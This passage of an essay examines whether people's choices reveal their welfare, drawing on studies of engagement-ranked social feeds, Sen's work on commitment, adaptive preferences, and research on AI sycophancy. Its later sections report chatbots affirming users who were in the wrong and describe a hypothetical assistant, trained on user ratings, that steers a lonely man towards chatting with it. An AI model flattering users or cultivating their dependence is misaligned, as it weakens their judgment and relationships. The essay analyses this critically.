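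engagement = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

where engagement is the number of items they look at. The second phase adds to engagement and subtracts from welfare.

To see how badly this can mislead a company, let v = 2 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Engagement | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Slightly moreish | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
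| Very moreish | 0.9 | 0.91 | 20 | 0 |

The second and fourth feeds both double engagement, so a company that tested them against the original would think them equally good. But the second feed doubles the user's welfare, while the fourth reduces it to zero. If the company makes the fourth feed any more moreish, the user foresees that visits will do more harm than good and deletes the app. Engagement then drops suddenly from 20 to 0, although every earlier change had seemed to the company to please the user.

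Gripping videos are often better, so companies should not remove everything moreish. Suppose that value rises with moreishness, so that v = 2 + p, and q stays at 0.9. Welfare then climbs from 10 to about 14.7 as p goes from 0 to 0.68, and falls to zero by p = 0.95. Engagement rises throughout, so it is a good guide to welfare only until p reaches about 0.68.

Engagement can also mislead when nobody is tempted. For someone with a dripping tap, one short video might be worth 6, or 5 after subtracting 1 for the time it takes. A series of ten videos worth 1.3 each would leave them only 3 better off after the same subtraction for each video, but the company would record ten times the engagement. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, if the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best content available, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower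 value per item. If nothing on offer is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable, maximising engagement is nearly as good for the user as maximising welfare.

A company can't tell from the length of visits which case it is in, but other evidence would help. It could suggest a break. People who still want more will mostly carry on, while those who have stopped getting anything out of the visit will have a chance to leave. It could check whether fewer people visit as visits get longer, or ask people how satisfied they were and compare the answers with how long they stayed. Satisfaction that rises with the length of a visit and then falls would suggest content that is both valuable and moreish.

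Allcott and colleagues make a similar distinction between addictive features and merely engaging ones. People choosing in advance would want to spend less time with addictive features and might want to spend more with engaging ones.

The model's assumption that users correctly foresee how their visits will go is probably too optimistic. Under that assumption, they never use a feed that makes them worse off on average. In the phone experiment, people without limits or payments underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use. That error is only 4%, but someone who makes a larger one could keep visiting long after they should have quit. A company therefore shouldn't infer from users' repeat visits that they are doing well.

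People may also stay on a platform because everyone else has. Allcott and colleagues cite work by Leonardo Bursztyn and others suggesting that some users would prefer a platform not to exist but stay for fear of missing out. Even a calm choice to keep the app, made well in advance, would not reveal that preference. As Kőszegi and Rabin pointed out, choices from a menu do not show whether the menu itself is good for the person.

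### What feeds show and what users say they want

Whether real feeds are more like crisps or salad is an empirical question. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied it with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They registered their hypotheses and analysis beforehand. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Comparing the two sets separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of whom people chose to follow. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

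Users liked the ranked tweets slightly more overall than those in the plain chronological list, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked the political tweets the ranking selected less than the political tweets in the chronological list, by 0.18. The selected political tweets were much angrier (0.75). The ranking also favoured tweets whose authors were hostile to their political opponents (0.24), and reading its political selections made people feel worse about the side they opposed (−0.17). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when tweets were ranked. So for politics, at least, time spent was a poor guide to what people said they wanted.

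A second study suggests why. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, achievement and caring for others. They used a language model to rate how strongly posts expressed each value, then correlated each person's ranking of the values with the ranking in the posts. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse.

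The posts from accounts that users followed matched the users' values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values that X's ranking promoted among those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with the users' own values. The ranking promoted posts about obeying rules, security and tradition, and demoted posts about caring. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

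Epstein and colleagues also found that Democrats and Republicans mostly reposted and liked posts that fitted their values. The posts they replied to fitted much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative (−0.07). This could matter a great deal because, according to code that Twitter published in 2023, the ranking gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Someone who replies to a post to insult its author may therefore get more posts like it.

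This explanation is plausible but unproven. The figures on likes, reposts and replies come from only 961 actions, few of them replies, by 149 people, and the researchers have not yet tested whether replying causes the mismatch. Holding a value is also different from wanting to read posts that express it, since someone who values tolerance may want to know what intolerant politicians are saying.

Still, the contrast between the actions is useful to a helper. Following an account and reposting are choices too, and they agreed with people's stated values. The trouble seems to come less from learning from behaviour than from giving so much weight to the behaviour that reveals least about what people value.

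### Letting users set the ranking

One alternative is to let people say directly what their feed should promote. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built a system that scores each post from 0 to 6 on each of the same 19 values. Users give each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system ranks posts by the weighted total of their scores. If someone puts 1 on caring and −0.5 on wealth, a post that scores 6 for caring and 2 for wealth gets 6 − 1 = 5.

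The researchers first tested whether people could tell the feeds apart. For each of 141 participants, they ranked posts from the person's feed by a single value that mattered to that person, then showed the result next to the ordinary feed without labels. Participants correctly identified the re-ranked feed 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They always recognised a feed ranked by concern for nature but could not recognise one ranked by avoiding upsetting others.

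In a second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues report that recognition fell from 73% with one slider to 62% with several. The new order of posts was almost uncorrelated with the original (0.06). So the sliders change the feed in a way that people can partly recognise, but the experiments did not test whether this made anyone better off.

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* comes closer to testing that. It compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed them more. But they felt the second kind was a better use of their time, and they were more willing to pay for a service that provided it and to use that service again.

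The title says that this makes users better off, and that may well be true. But someone who thinks welfare consists of pleasure could point to the greater enjoyment and conclude the opposite. The result is more useful to a company that wants to know whether following people's ideals would drive them away, since here it made them more willing to return.

### When stated preferences mislead

Economists have traditionally distrusted what people say they want, because it may not predict what they do and because people may give the answer they think the researcher wants. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to reduce the second problem by having 20 young Americans design a news feed for an imaginary person. The participants said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources.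 The study can't show how common this mismatch is, because the researchers left out people whose words and behaviour agreed.

Ranking tweets by what people sincerely say they want to see can still have unwelcome effects. From roughly twenty tweets collected for each person, Milli and colleagues picked the ten that the person most wanted to see. This list was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's ranking. But almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side, and almost all of the fall in hostility from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's ranking.

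This casts doubt on the idea that people's reflective preferences are wiser. An earlier study of Facebook by Amanda Agan and others found that ranking by stated preferences reduced how much people saw from their own racial or religious group, which suggested that people favour their own group on impulse and would correct this on reflection. But in politics, people seem to favour their own side even on reflection. A helper who follows these preferences may give people what they want while making it harder for them to find out that they are wrong, or to get on with their neighbours.

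The small selection of tweets may partly explain the problem. About half came from a ranking that favoured angry tweets, so there may have been few polite ones from the other side to pick. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, hostility fell a lot without people seeing more from their own side. This worked only because people were indifferent between many of the tweets. If someone prefers the hostile tweet, the company has to decide whether to overrule them. Epstein also warns, in Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, that ranking by people's own values could produce feeds that merely echo their tastes.

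People click constantly but rarely answer surveys, so a company has to predict most stated preferences from a small number of answers. According to Milli and colleagues, many platforms already combine such predictions with engagement, and experts from seven of them agreed that doing so can make users more likely to stay. That is encouraging, but a company could also improve its survey scores by flattering people.

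What people say they want is a better guide before a feed has influenced them than afterwards. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) describes an experiment in which nearly 5,000 American users spent seven weeks in 2023 with either a ranked or a chronological feed. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more engaged and moved towards more conservative positions on some issues, while those who switched the other way showed no comparable change. If a company turned off its ranking and then asked people what they wanted to read, their answers might still partly reflect what the ranking had shown them.

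## Choices made from duty, promise or concern for others

Some people knowingly choose something that leaves them worse off and would do the same again, unlike the woman who scrolled until midnight and wished the next day that she had gone to bed. For example, a man gives up his only free Saturday to help a colleague he doesn't much like move house, because he said he would. He knew the work would be hard, and on Sunday he has no regrets. But someone trying to help him who took his choice as a sign of what is good for him would wrongly conclude that he would benefit from helping more people move.

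Amartya Sen, who wrote about such choices for decades, argued in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) that economists who infer welfare from choices ignore other evidence of what people want, such as what people say. He argued that they also assume too much, because a choice may be a compromise between several considerations, and the person's own welfare may be only one of them.

### Sympathy and commitment

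In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) distinguished two kinds of concern for others. If hearing about torture makes you feel sick, that is sympathy, because other people's suffering lowers your own welfare. If it does not make you feel worse, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, that is commitment. More exactly, people act from commitment when they choose an option that they expect to leave them worse off than another available option. This excludes people who harm themselves by accident, like the man who ordered the wrong dish.

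Suppose two people each give £50 to flood victims after watching the news. The first was too upset to enjoy the evening and felt much better after giving. The second felt fine before and after, except for minding the loss of the £50, but thought that people whose homes hadn't flooded ought to help. The first donor gave out of sympathy and did what was best for themselves, so choices of this kind are still a guide to the chooser's welfare. The second donor gave out of duty, and that gift is no evidence that giving was good for the donor.

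Sen calls acting on sympathy egoistic, but feeling sympathy is not the same as acting on it. Someone upset by the floods might give money without hoping to feel better, so the label may be less harsh on the first donor than it seems. In a 2019 paper on misreadings of this part of Sen's work, Peacock concludes that altruism can fit either sympathy or commitment, depending on how altruism is defined.

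Sen illustrates the difference between sympathy and duty with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. Boy A tells boy B to choose, and B takes the large one. A complains that this is unfair. B asks which apple A would have taken, and when A says the small one, B replies that A has no reason to complain, since that is the one he got. If A would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because B's pleasure pleased him, he has lost nothing. His anger suggests that he would have taken it because he thought he should.

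It might also suggest that A wanted credit for good manners, or expected B to return them. In a chapter on norms and commitment, Peacock explains why Geoffrey Brennan doubted that the story shows commitment, and interprets A as following a norm. The story better supports the narrower claim that "A would have taken the small apple" does not imply "A is happy with the small apple".

How often this matters depends on the kind of choice. Sen thought commitment had little to do with most shopping, apart from the occasional boycott, so a barista can usually assume that regulars like what they order. Commitment matters more at work, because no employer can supervise everyone closely enough for self-interest alone to keep them working hard. A nurse who stays an hour late every night may love the ward, or she may think her patients would suffer if she left. A scheduling program that learned from her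 hours would give her longer shifts in either case.

### Two silent prisoners

Sen also used the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory. The police hold two men in separate cells and offer each the same deal.

| | His partner stays silent | His partner confesses |
|---|---|---|
| He stays silent | Both serve 2 years | He serves 20 years, his partner goes free |
| He confesses | He goes free, his partner serves 20 years | Both serve 10 years |

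Confessing shortens a prisoner's sentence by two years if his partner stays silent and by ten if his partner confesses. But if both confess, each serves ten years instead of the two he would have served if both had stayed silent. Suppose each man stays silent because he thinks it is wrong to inform on his partner, and would do so even if he knew his partner had confessed.

An observer who assumes that people choose the outcome they like best has to explain this by what each man feels about the sentences. Say that each wants to minimise

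his own years + w × his partner's years,

where w measures how much he cares about his partner. If the partner is silent, silence is better only if 2 + 2w is less than 20w, so w must be more than 1/9. If the partner has confessed, silence is better only if 20 is less than 10 + 10w, so w must be more than 1. The observer concludes that each man cares more about the other's years in prison than about his own, and would happily serve twenty years to set him free.

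The two men may in fact dislike each other. A lawyer who accepted the observer's conclusion would offer to add a year to his client's sentence for every year the court took off the partner's, and the client would be appalled. His silence showed only that he was unwilling to inform.

The observer would have been right that the men act as if they cared about each other, and by doing so each serves two years instead of ten. According to Sen, people who play such games in laboratories often choose the cooperative option, which some game theorists attribute to a lack of sophistication. Sen suggests that the players may be more sophisticated than the theory. They may have asked themselves what preferences they would like the other player to have, and then acted as if they had those preferences themselves. Sen may be right, but the players may also be confused or fond of each other, and no one could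 tell which from their choices alone.

### The last apple

Commitment can also make choices look inconsistent by the rule economists call contraction consistency. Under this rule, which Nielsen and Rehbeck tested, someone who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A from A and B.

Now imagine a polite guest at dinner. When the fruit bowl reaches her with one apple in it, she takes nothing, because she doesn't want to deprive anyone of the last one. When it reaches her with two, she takes one. Call taking nothing x, taking the first apple y and taking the second apple z. Then she chooses

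x from {x, y}, but y from {x, y, z}.

This breaks the rule, since she picks y from the larger menu and rejects it from the smaller one. But she would defend both choices, and most people would agree with her. She has not misjudged the apples or made an error in reasoning.

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's aims, values or norms. In another of Sen's examples, you accept an acquaintance's invitation to come in for tea, but you go home if the invitation is for tea or cocaine. Here the added option changes your choice because you learn something about your host from it, rather than because of manners.

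In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen added that people can care about the act of choosing as well as the result. A guest at a garden party might be delighted if the host led him to the most comfortable chair, but he would not race the other guests to it. His choices make him appear to prefer hard chairs, so a host who learned only from what guests took would leave him in one. The dinner host, learning the same way, would stop offering apples to the polite guest, when the kind thing would be to put the last one on her plate or buy more.

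### Making the choices consistent again

The best defence of the rule is that "taking an apple" was a bad description of what the guest did. She ranks

taking an apple and leaving one > taking nothing > taking the last apple.

Both her choices fit this ranking, so she has broken no rule. The new description also seems to match how she saw her options, and we can use it to predict that she will probably leave the last pear and the last biscuit too.

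As with the tea drinker's cycle, someone has to judge which differences between options count. If the description of an option includes everything else on the menu, then no option appears on two menus, and nobody can violate contraction consistency. We need to know something about table manners to decide that being the last apple matters and being the second of three does not. This is the kind of outside information that Sen said we would need.

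Hausman's definition of preference offers a more general solution, because it already takes duties and promises into account. On that definition, the man who spends Saturday carrying a sofa prefers to carry it, and the prisoners prefer silence. Hausman thinks Sen was wrong to suggest that economists ordinarily use "prefers" to mean "is better off with". A voter can, without contradiction, prefer that one party win control of the Senate while being certain that the result will not affect her own life.

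Hausman seems to be right about the word, and a helper needs this kind of ranking to predict what someone will do. But the ranking no longer measures welfare. Suppose an economist gives the guest's three options utilities of 2, 1 and 0. The economist can use these numbers to predict correctly that she will leave the last apple, but anyone who read them as a measure of her welfare would wrongly conclude that the apple would do her harm.

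Sen had made a similar complaint about revealed preference. If economists define people's utility by what they choose, an egoist, an altruist and a militant with strong class loyalties all maximise their own utility in "this enchanted world of definitions".

### Rankings of rankings

Sen proposed that we stop using one ranking for so many purposes. A person can rank the same options in several ways and can also rank those rankings. Suppose a neighbour asks a man for help moving house. The man could help all day, help for the morning, lend his van or stay at home.

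| Ranking | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M: what he thinks morally best | All day | Morning | Van | Home |
| C: what he would choose | Morning | All day | Van | Home |
| A: his welfare, including sympathy | Van | Home | Morning | All day |
| B: his welfare, ignoring sympathy | Home | Van | Morning | All day |

He would enjoy his neighbour's relief enough to make lending the van worthwhile, so A differs from B. He thinks acting on C is morally better than acting on A, and acting on A is better than acting on B, so his moral ranking of the rankings is M, C, A, B. This ordering contains more information than M alone because it shows how he judges the compromises that fall short of his ideal.

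John Harsanyi, an economist who defended utilitarianism, had earlier divided a person's preferences into two kinds, "ethical" ones formed from an impartial point of view and "subjective" ones that express what the person actually prefers. Sen thought two kinds were too few, because a man who is loyal to his neighbours or his trade union may sacrifice his own interests without being impartial towards everyone.

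People can prefer one ranking of options to another for reasons other than morality. Someone who says "I wish I liked vegetarian food more" prefers a ranking they don't have. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) points out that this preference can affect what they do. They may order the vegetables, though they would enjoy the lamb more, because they would like to be the sort of person who orders vegetables. A restaurant app might then wrongly record the vegetables as their favourite dish.

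A record of choices reveals at most C. To learn the others, a helper has to ask, and Sen suggests a way of asking that also shows how strong the preferences are. The helper takes part of the man's welfare ranking (van, home, morning) and asks him which of two wrong versions of it is closer to the truth, much as the police ask a witness which of two photographs looks more like the suspect.

- home, van, morning
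- van, morning, home

If he says the first, swapping the van and staying at home distorts his ranking less than swapping staying at home and the morning. The difference in his welfare between the van and staying at home must therefore be smaller than the difference between staying at home and the morning. With enough questions of this kind, one could in theory measure his welfare as precisely as one liked. In practice, most people would give up long before that, and Sen does not recommend it as the best method. But it shows that people can give information about their welfare that their choices between the options leave out.

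Sen admits that a structure is not a theory, and the man's adviser cannot use this one to decide which ranking to follow. *Amartya Sen's commitments* makes the related point that nobody has a good account of how principles, loyalties and self-interest combine into a decision. If the man thinks he ought to help all day but plans to help only for the morning, he may be making a sensible compromise or asking too little of himself. An adviser could ask him which it is, though he may not know.

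### When someone else pays

Suppose now that a helper knows all of a client's preferences perfectly. The client wants to get a former colleague sacked and asks for help with an anonymous letter to her employer. He is calm, understands what will happen and would be delighted by the result. The helper should still refuse, because the colleague would lose her job.

Spiteful preferences were awkward for Harsanyi, who thought that what is good for society depends on adding up how far people get what they want. If ten spiteful people would each gain 3 units of utility from someone's humiliation, and the victim would lose 20, the total rises by 10. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), Harsanyi excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice, which leaves only the victim's loss of 20. He argued that our moral obligations to others come from goodwill towards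 them, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help that person hurt another out of spite.

Other utilitarians found the exclusion arbitrary. J. J. C. Smart imagined a universe whose only conscious being is a sadist who wrongly believes that others are in agony and enjoys the thought. Smart thought this universe was better than an empty one, since the sadist is happy and can harm nobody. If Smart is right, malicious pleasure has some value in itself, and the letter is wrong because of what it does to the colleague. Many people would reject Smart's verdict, but doing so requires a view about which pleasures are good, and the client's preferences cannot supply that view.

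It is also hard to say which preferences are antisocial. A worker who minds that a colleague earns more for the same job may be envious or may have noticed an injustice, and might answer a survey the same way in either case. Excluding all preferences that involve resentment would leave out some of the people with the best reasons to complain.

The more serious problem for a helper is that most harm involves no malice. A developer who wants to evict forty families to build offices may wish them well and only want the land. Harsanyi's rule would still count this preference. A woman who wants to write a vicious letter to her former boss and then burn it has a malicious wish, but a helper could safely assist her. A client's motive helps predict what they will do next, but asking who will get hurt is a better way to decide whether to help.

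Nor can a helper refuse whenever someone else loses. Helping one applicant with a job interview makes the other applicants less likely to get the job. Helping a woman leave her husband may break his heart. Most people think that both kinds of help are fine, because the other applicants have no right to the job and the husband has no right to make her stay. The families in the flats may have a lease. These are judgments about what people owe each other, and a helper could study the client's choices for a lifetime without learning them. (An adviser who hears only one side of a quarrel is badly placed to make them, and may find it easier to agree with the client.)

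### Clients who break their own rules

Sometimes the client agrees that the choice is wrong. A landlord thinks it is dishonest to invent damage to a flat, but he does it every year to keep his tenants' deposits. He knows all the facts and is richer for it, so a helper has no reason to object based on his choices or his welfare, but does have one based on his own moral ranking. A letting agent who reminded him of that ranking would be appealing to a standard he already accepts. Even if he did not accept that standard, the tenants' claim to their money would be a good reason to remind him of it.

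A helper should not always hold people to their principles, however. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck believes that it is wrong to help Jim escape from slavery, because his upbringing has taught him that Jim is someone's property. A helper who held Huck to that belief would have told him to give Jim up. Huck means to do so when men come looking for runaways, but he lies to protect Jim instead, and afterwards feels that he has done wrong. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett discussed the case in 1974 as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality.

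Huck and the landlord both acted against their principles, but only Huck's choice was a better guide than his conscience. We couldn't tell this just from knowing that they had acted against their principles, but we can because we also know that slavery is wrong and that the deposits belong to the tenants.

### Advice to break a promise

A helper can also err by paying too much attention to the client's comfort. A woman has promised to visit her old teacher in hospital on Sunday, two hours away by train. Her assistant estimates that the visit will lower her welfare by 4. A day at home would raise it by 3, but her guilt would lower it by 8, for a total of −5. The assistant therefore advises her to go.

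This is good advice for a bad reason, because the assistant treats her promise only as a source of discomfort. If a convincing story about a cold would reduce her guilt from 8 to 2, staying at home would be worth 3 − 2 = 1, and the assistant would draft a message giving that excuse.

Sen offered a wider definition of commitment to deal with this difficulty. On the narrow definition, she isn't acting from commitment, because going is better for her than staying at home and feeling guilty. The wider definition also covers people whose choice is best for them, if they would have made the same choice in at least one situation where it wasn't. The assistant could ask whether she would still want to go if she knew she wouldn't feel guilty. If she says yes, it should book the train. If she says no, making an excuse might leave her better off, but the teacher would still be expecting her.

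She can serve aims she doesn't share. The teacher may have asked her to bring a poetry magazine that she thinks is dreadful. Sen's later paper *Why exactly is commitment important for rationality* argues that people can have good reason to take account of other people's goals, and to follow rules that go beyond pursuing their own. One could reply that her goal is to be a good friend, and the magazine is a means to it. Either way, an assistant that inferred her taste in poetry from what she carries would recommend some poems she dislikes.

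A helper need not defend every promise exactly as it was made. If the ward has moved visiting hours, or the teacher is having an operation on Sunday and would much rather have the visit on Tuesday, the visitor would want to know. The teacher can release her from the promise, and the assistant can offer to ring and ask.

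## Wants shaped by narrow options or by the adviser

The woman taking a poetry magazine to the hospital could explain why she was going. People cannot always explain their wants so well, and sometimes the true explanation would give them a reason to doubt the want. In Aesop's fable, a hungry fox jumps for some grapes, fails to reach them and decides that they are sour. A helper who asked the fox what it wanted to eat, and went by the answer, would not bring it grapes.

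In the early 1980s, the philosopher Jon Elster used the fable of the fox and the grapes to describe adaptive preferences, which change to fit what a person can get. In *Sour grapes* (2010), a chapter version of the argument, Elster asks why we should judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants if it has already reduced those wants. The fox thinks the grapes are sour only because it could not have them, so its opinion is a poor reason for giving them to someone else, even if the fox loses nothing by the standard of satisfied wants.

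The fox in the fable wrongly believes the grapes are sour, and a helper could correct that by giving it one to taste. It would be harder to help a fox that knew the grapes were sweet but had stopped wanting them. That fox would pass a test of whether it understood its options.

LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, on Elster's account, people adapt their preferences without being aware of it, to escape the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. So a monk who deliberately trains himself to want less is not an example, and neither is someone who moves to the city and discovers that it suits her. Elster suggested that learning can often be told from adaptation by whether the preference changes back. If a man prefers the country while he lives there, the city once he has moved, and the country again when he returns, he is probably adapting rather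 than learning.

### People who ask for too little

In 1944, a year after the Bengal famine, surveyors near Calcutta asked widows and widowers about their health. Amartya Sen, who drew attention to the results in the 1980s, reported that 48.5% of the widowers but only 2.5% of the widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. Widows were among the most neglected people in rural India, so Sen did not conclude that they were healthier. They seem to have expected so little that they didn't see their condition as a reason to complain.

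Martha Nussbaum, who developed the capability approach with Sen, described a similar case in 2000. (The approach judges how well people's lives are going by what they can do and be, rather than by how satisfied they are.) Women in a desert region of Andhra Pradesh were malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water, but did not consider their conditions unhealthy. After a government programme encouraged them to think about their situation, they began demanding water, electricity and visits from a health worker. The programme made them less satisfied, but it is hard to believe it made them worse off.

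This can mislead a helper. Suppose an aid agency has one water pump to give away and asks two villages how much they want it, from 0 to 10. People in the first village already have a pump, and they answer 7 because they know how much time it saves and would like a shorter queue. Women in the second village walk three hours a day to a river, and they answer 4 because they have always done so. If the agency followed these answers, it would give the first village a second pump. Observing behavior instead might not help, because people who expect nothing rarely apply for aid.

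However, people who say they want little sometimes want more than they admit. The economist Bina Agarwal argued against Sen that women who put up with unfair treatment may understand their own interests well but have no safe way to pursue them. A woman who says she isn't hungry while her husband eats may be very hungry. If so, she needs food and some protection from her husband, and trying to raise her expectations would not help.

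### Whether it insults people to call their preferences adaptive

In a 1999 study by Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger, 54% of people with serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argued in 2009 that we can dismiss such answers as adaptive only if we have already decided that disability makes life worse. If she is right, treating them like the answers of the Bengali widows assumes the point in dispute.

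This seems right, but adjusting to a limit can bring real gains, not only lower standards. A man who loses his hearing and learns to sign gains a language and probably some friends. Almost everyone's preferences have also adapted to something. Few adults who wanted to be astronauts as children still do, and it would be unhelpful to treat them all as victims of narrow options.

The history of a preference is not enough to discredit it, so most accounts add a standard of what is good for people. Nussbaum uses a list of ten central capabilities, including bodily health and the ability to form one's own plan of life. Serene Khader (2011) uses a less detailed idea of basic flourishing, meant to be acceptable to people from very different cultures. Khader calls a preference inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, if it formed in conditions that were bad for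 flourishing, and if we believe the person could be persuaded to change it after examining it and experiencing better conditions.

The last part of the definition protects people from some insults because it is a prediction that might be wrong. A helper who installs a pump and finds the women still walking to the river should ask what they get from the walk. It may be the only hour when nobody is listening to them. Khader also wants helpers to form their view by talking with the people concerned.

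Critics object that somebody still has to define basic flourishing, and that this tends to be whoever is paying for the help. Rosa Terlazzo proposed in 2016 that the standard should apply to the options a person has rather than to what they end up preferring. A woman who could leave home, earn a living and keep her children, but who chooses to obey her husband, would then not count as having an adaptive preference. This approach is more respectful, though it still requires a judgment about which options everyone should have. A mistake in that judgment usually does little harm if the helper only adds an option, because people can ignore it.

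### Advice that changes the person who takes it

Sometimes the adviser has caused the want. Suppose a retired man asks an assistant how to spend his evenings and spends a year doing whatever it suggests. He rates each activity before he starts and would rate it again after the year.

| What the assistant suggests | Rating before | Rating after a year of it |
|---|---|---|
| Singing in a choir | 6 | 8 |
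| Playing chess online | 4 | 7 |
| Chatting with the assistant | 2 | 9 |

Suppose also that whichever activity he takes up becomes his favourite, because he gets used to it and loses touch with the others. He will then approve of the advice at the end of the year no matter what it was, so his approval cannot show that the advice was good.

Less extreme cases have the same problem to a smaller degree. Say that half of an adviser's recommendations are good. If clients approve of 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones, the chance that an approved recommendation is good is

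0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%.

But if following bad advice tends to bring clients round to it, so that they approve of 80% of the bad recommendations, the chance is only

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 53%,

which is barely better than the 50% we started with.

If a company trains the assistant to get the highest possible rating at the end of the year, the assistant will suggest that the man chat with it, which is what he wanted least. The rating is 9 whether he has discovered that he loves conversation, much as people come to love olives, or has stopped ringing his friends and has nobody else to talk to.

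### Eleven chatbots and a quarrel

An adviser can also change someone's mind by telling them they were right. Researchers call it sycophancy when AI systems agree with, flatter or validate their users too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how common sycophancy is and how it affects people.

The researchers gave 11 language models 3,027 requests for personal advice and recorded how often the replies affirmed what the user had done or planned to do. Their headline finding, that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, understates the difference. For the advice requests, they report a gap of 48%, which their chart shows as percentage points above a human rate of 39%. The models' rate was therefore about 87%, more than twice the human rate. These rates exclude replies that took no side,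 and the typical model took a side on only 885 of the requests.

Some of those users may have deserved the support, so the researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time. When the researchers gave the models 6,560 statements about harmful conduct, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

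Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four quarrels and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, they discussed a real quarrel from their own past with a chatbot that either supported or criticised them over eight rounds of messages. Afterwards they rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair things. The figures compare people who got support with those who got criticism.

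| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. Neither a warm tone nor the label significantly changed these effects.

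People nevertheless preferred the flattering replies. They rated these replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and said they were more likely to come back (by 13% in the live chats). They also trusted the flattering model more, and often described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest". If a company had used these measures to choose an adviser, most of them would have favoured the one that left more quarrels unrepaired.

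### What the experiments compared

The experiments had no neutral condition, so they don't show that flattery made anyone more stubborn than they would have been without advice. The criticism may have made people more apologetic while the flattery had no effect. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) make this objection in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition and say that people often took neutral replies as mild approval.

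*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, including Cheng and Lee, 2026) did include a neutral chatbot. In a test with 1,099 people, one conversation with a flattering chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. These outcomes differ slightly from willingness to apologise, but they suggest that a good part of the original effect came from the criticism.

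It is also not certain that the people who apologised less were behaving worse. In the imagined quarrels, they took the role of someone the forum had blamed, but in the real ones the researchers heard only one side, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

In a letter to *Science*, Shaoshuai Meng questioned the comparison between chatbots and humans, objecting that people flatter each other too (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). The comparison used strangers on Reddit, who are blunt. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues reply that the right comparison depends on whether the user wants an adviser, a neutral outsider or something else, and that paid online workers gave similar results to the forum. They accept that nobody knows how friends would compare. But someone who asks a chatbot whether they were in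 the wrong presumably wants to know, and a friend who always tells them they weren't isn't much help either.

Conlon and Schwardmann's own results are more reassuring. They asked about 1,500 Americans to decide questions such as how much to save, how much to give to a stranger and what a company would earn. Participants said which way they were leaning and then, in some of the tasks, discussed the decision with a chatbot. About 62% of the considerations the chatbot raised supported the user's leaning. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after a chat than people who decided without one. Conlon and Schwardmann had also asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% expected the opposite.

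A chatbot that researchers told to be more flattering brought people together less, but still did not push them further apart than no chat did, probably because even a flattering adviser mentions some facts the user hadn't thought of. This is good evidence that flattering advice can be better than none when facts matter. It is weaker evidence about quarrels, where the chatbot has only the user's account.

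### Training on approval

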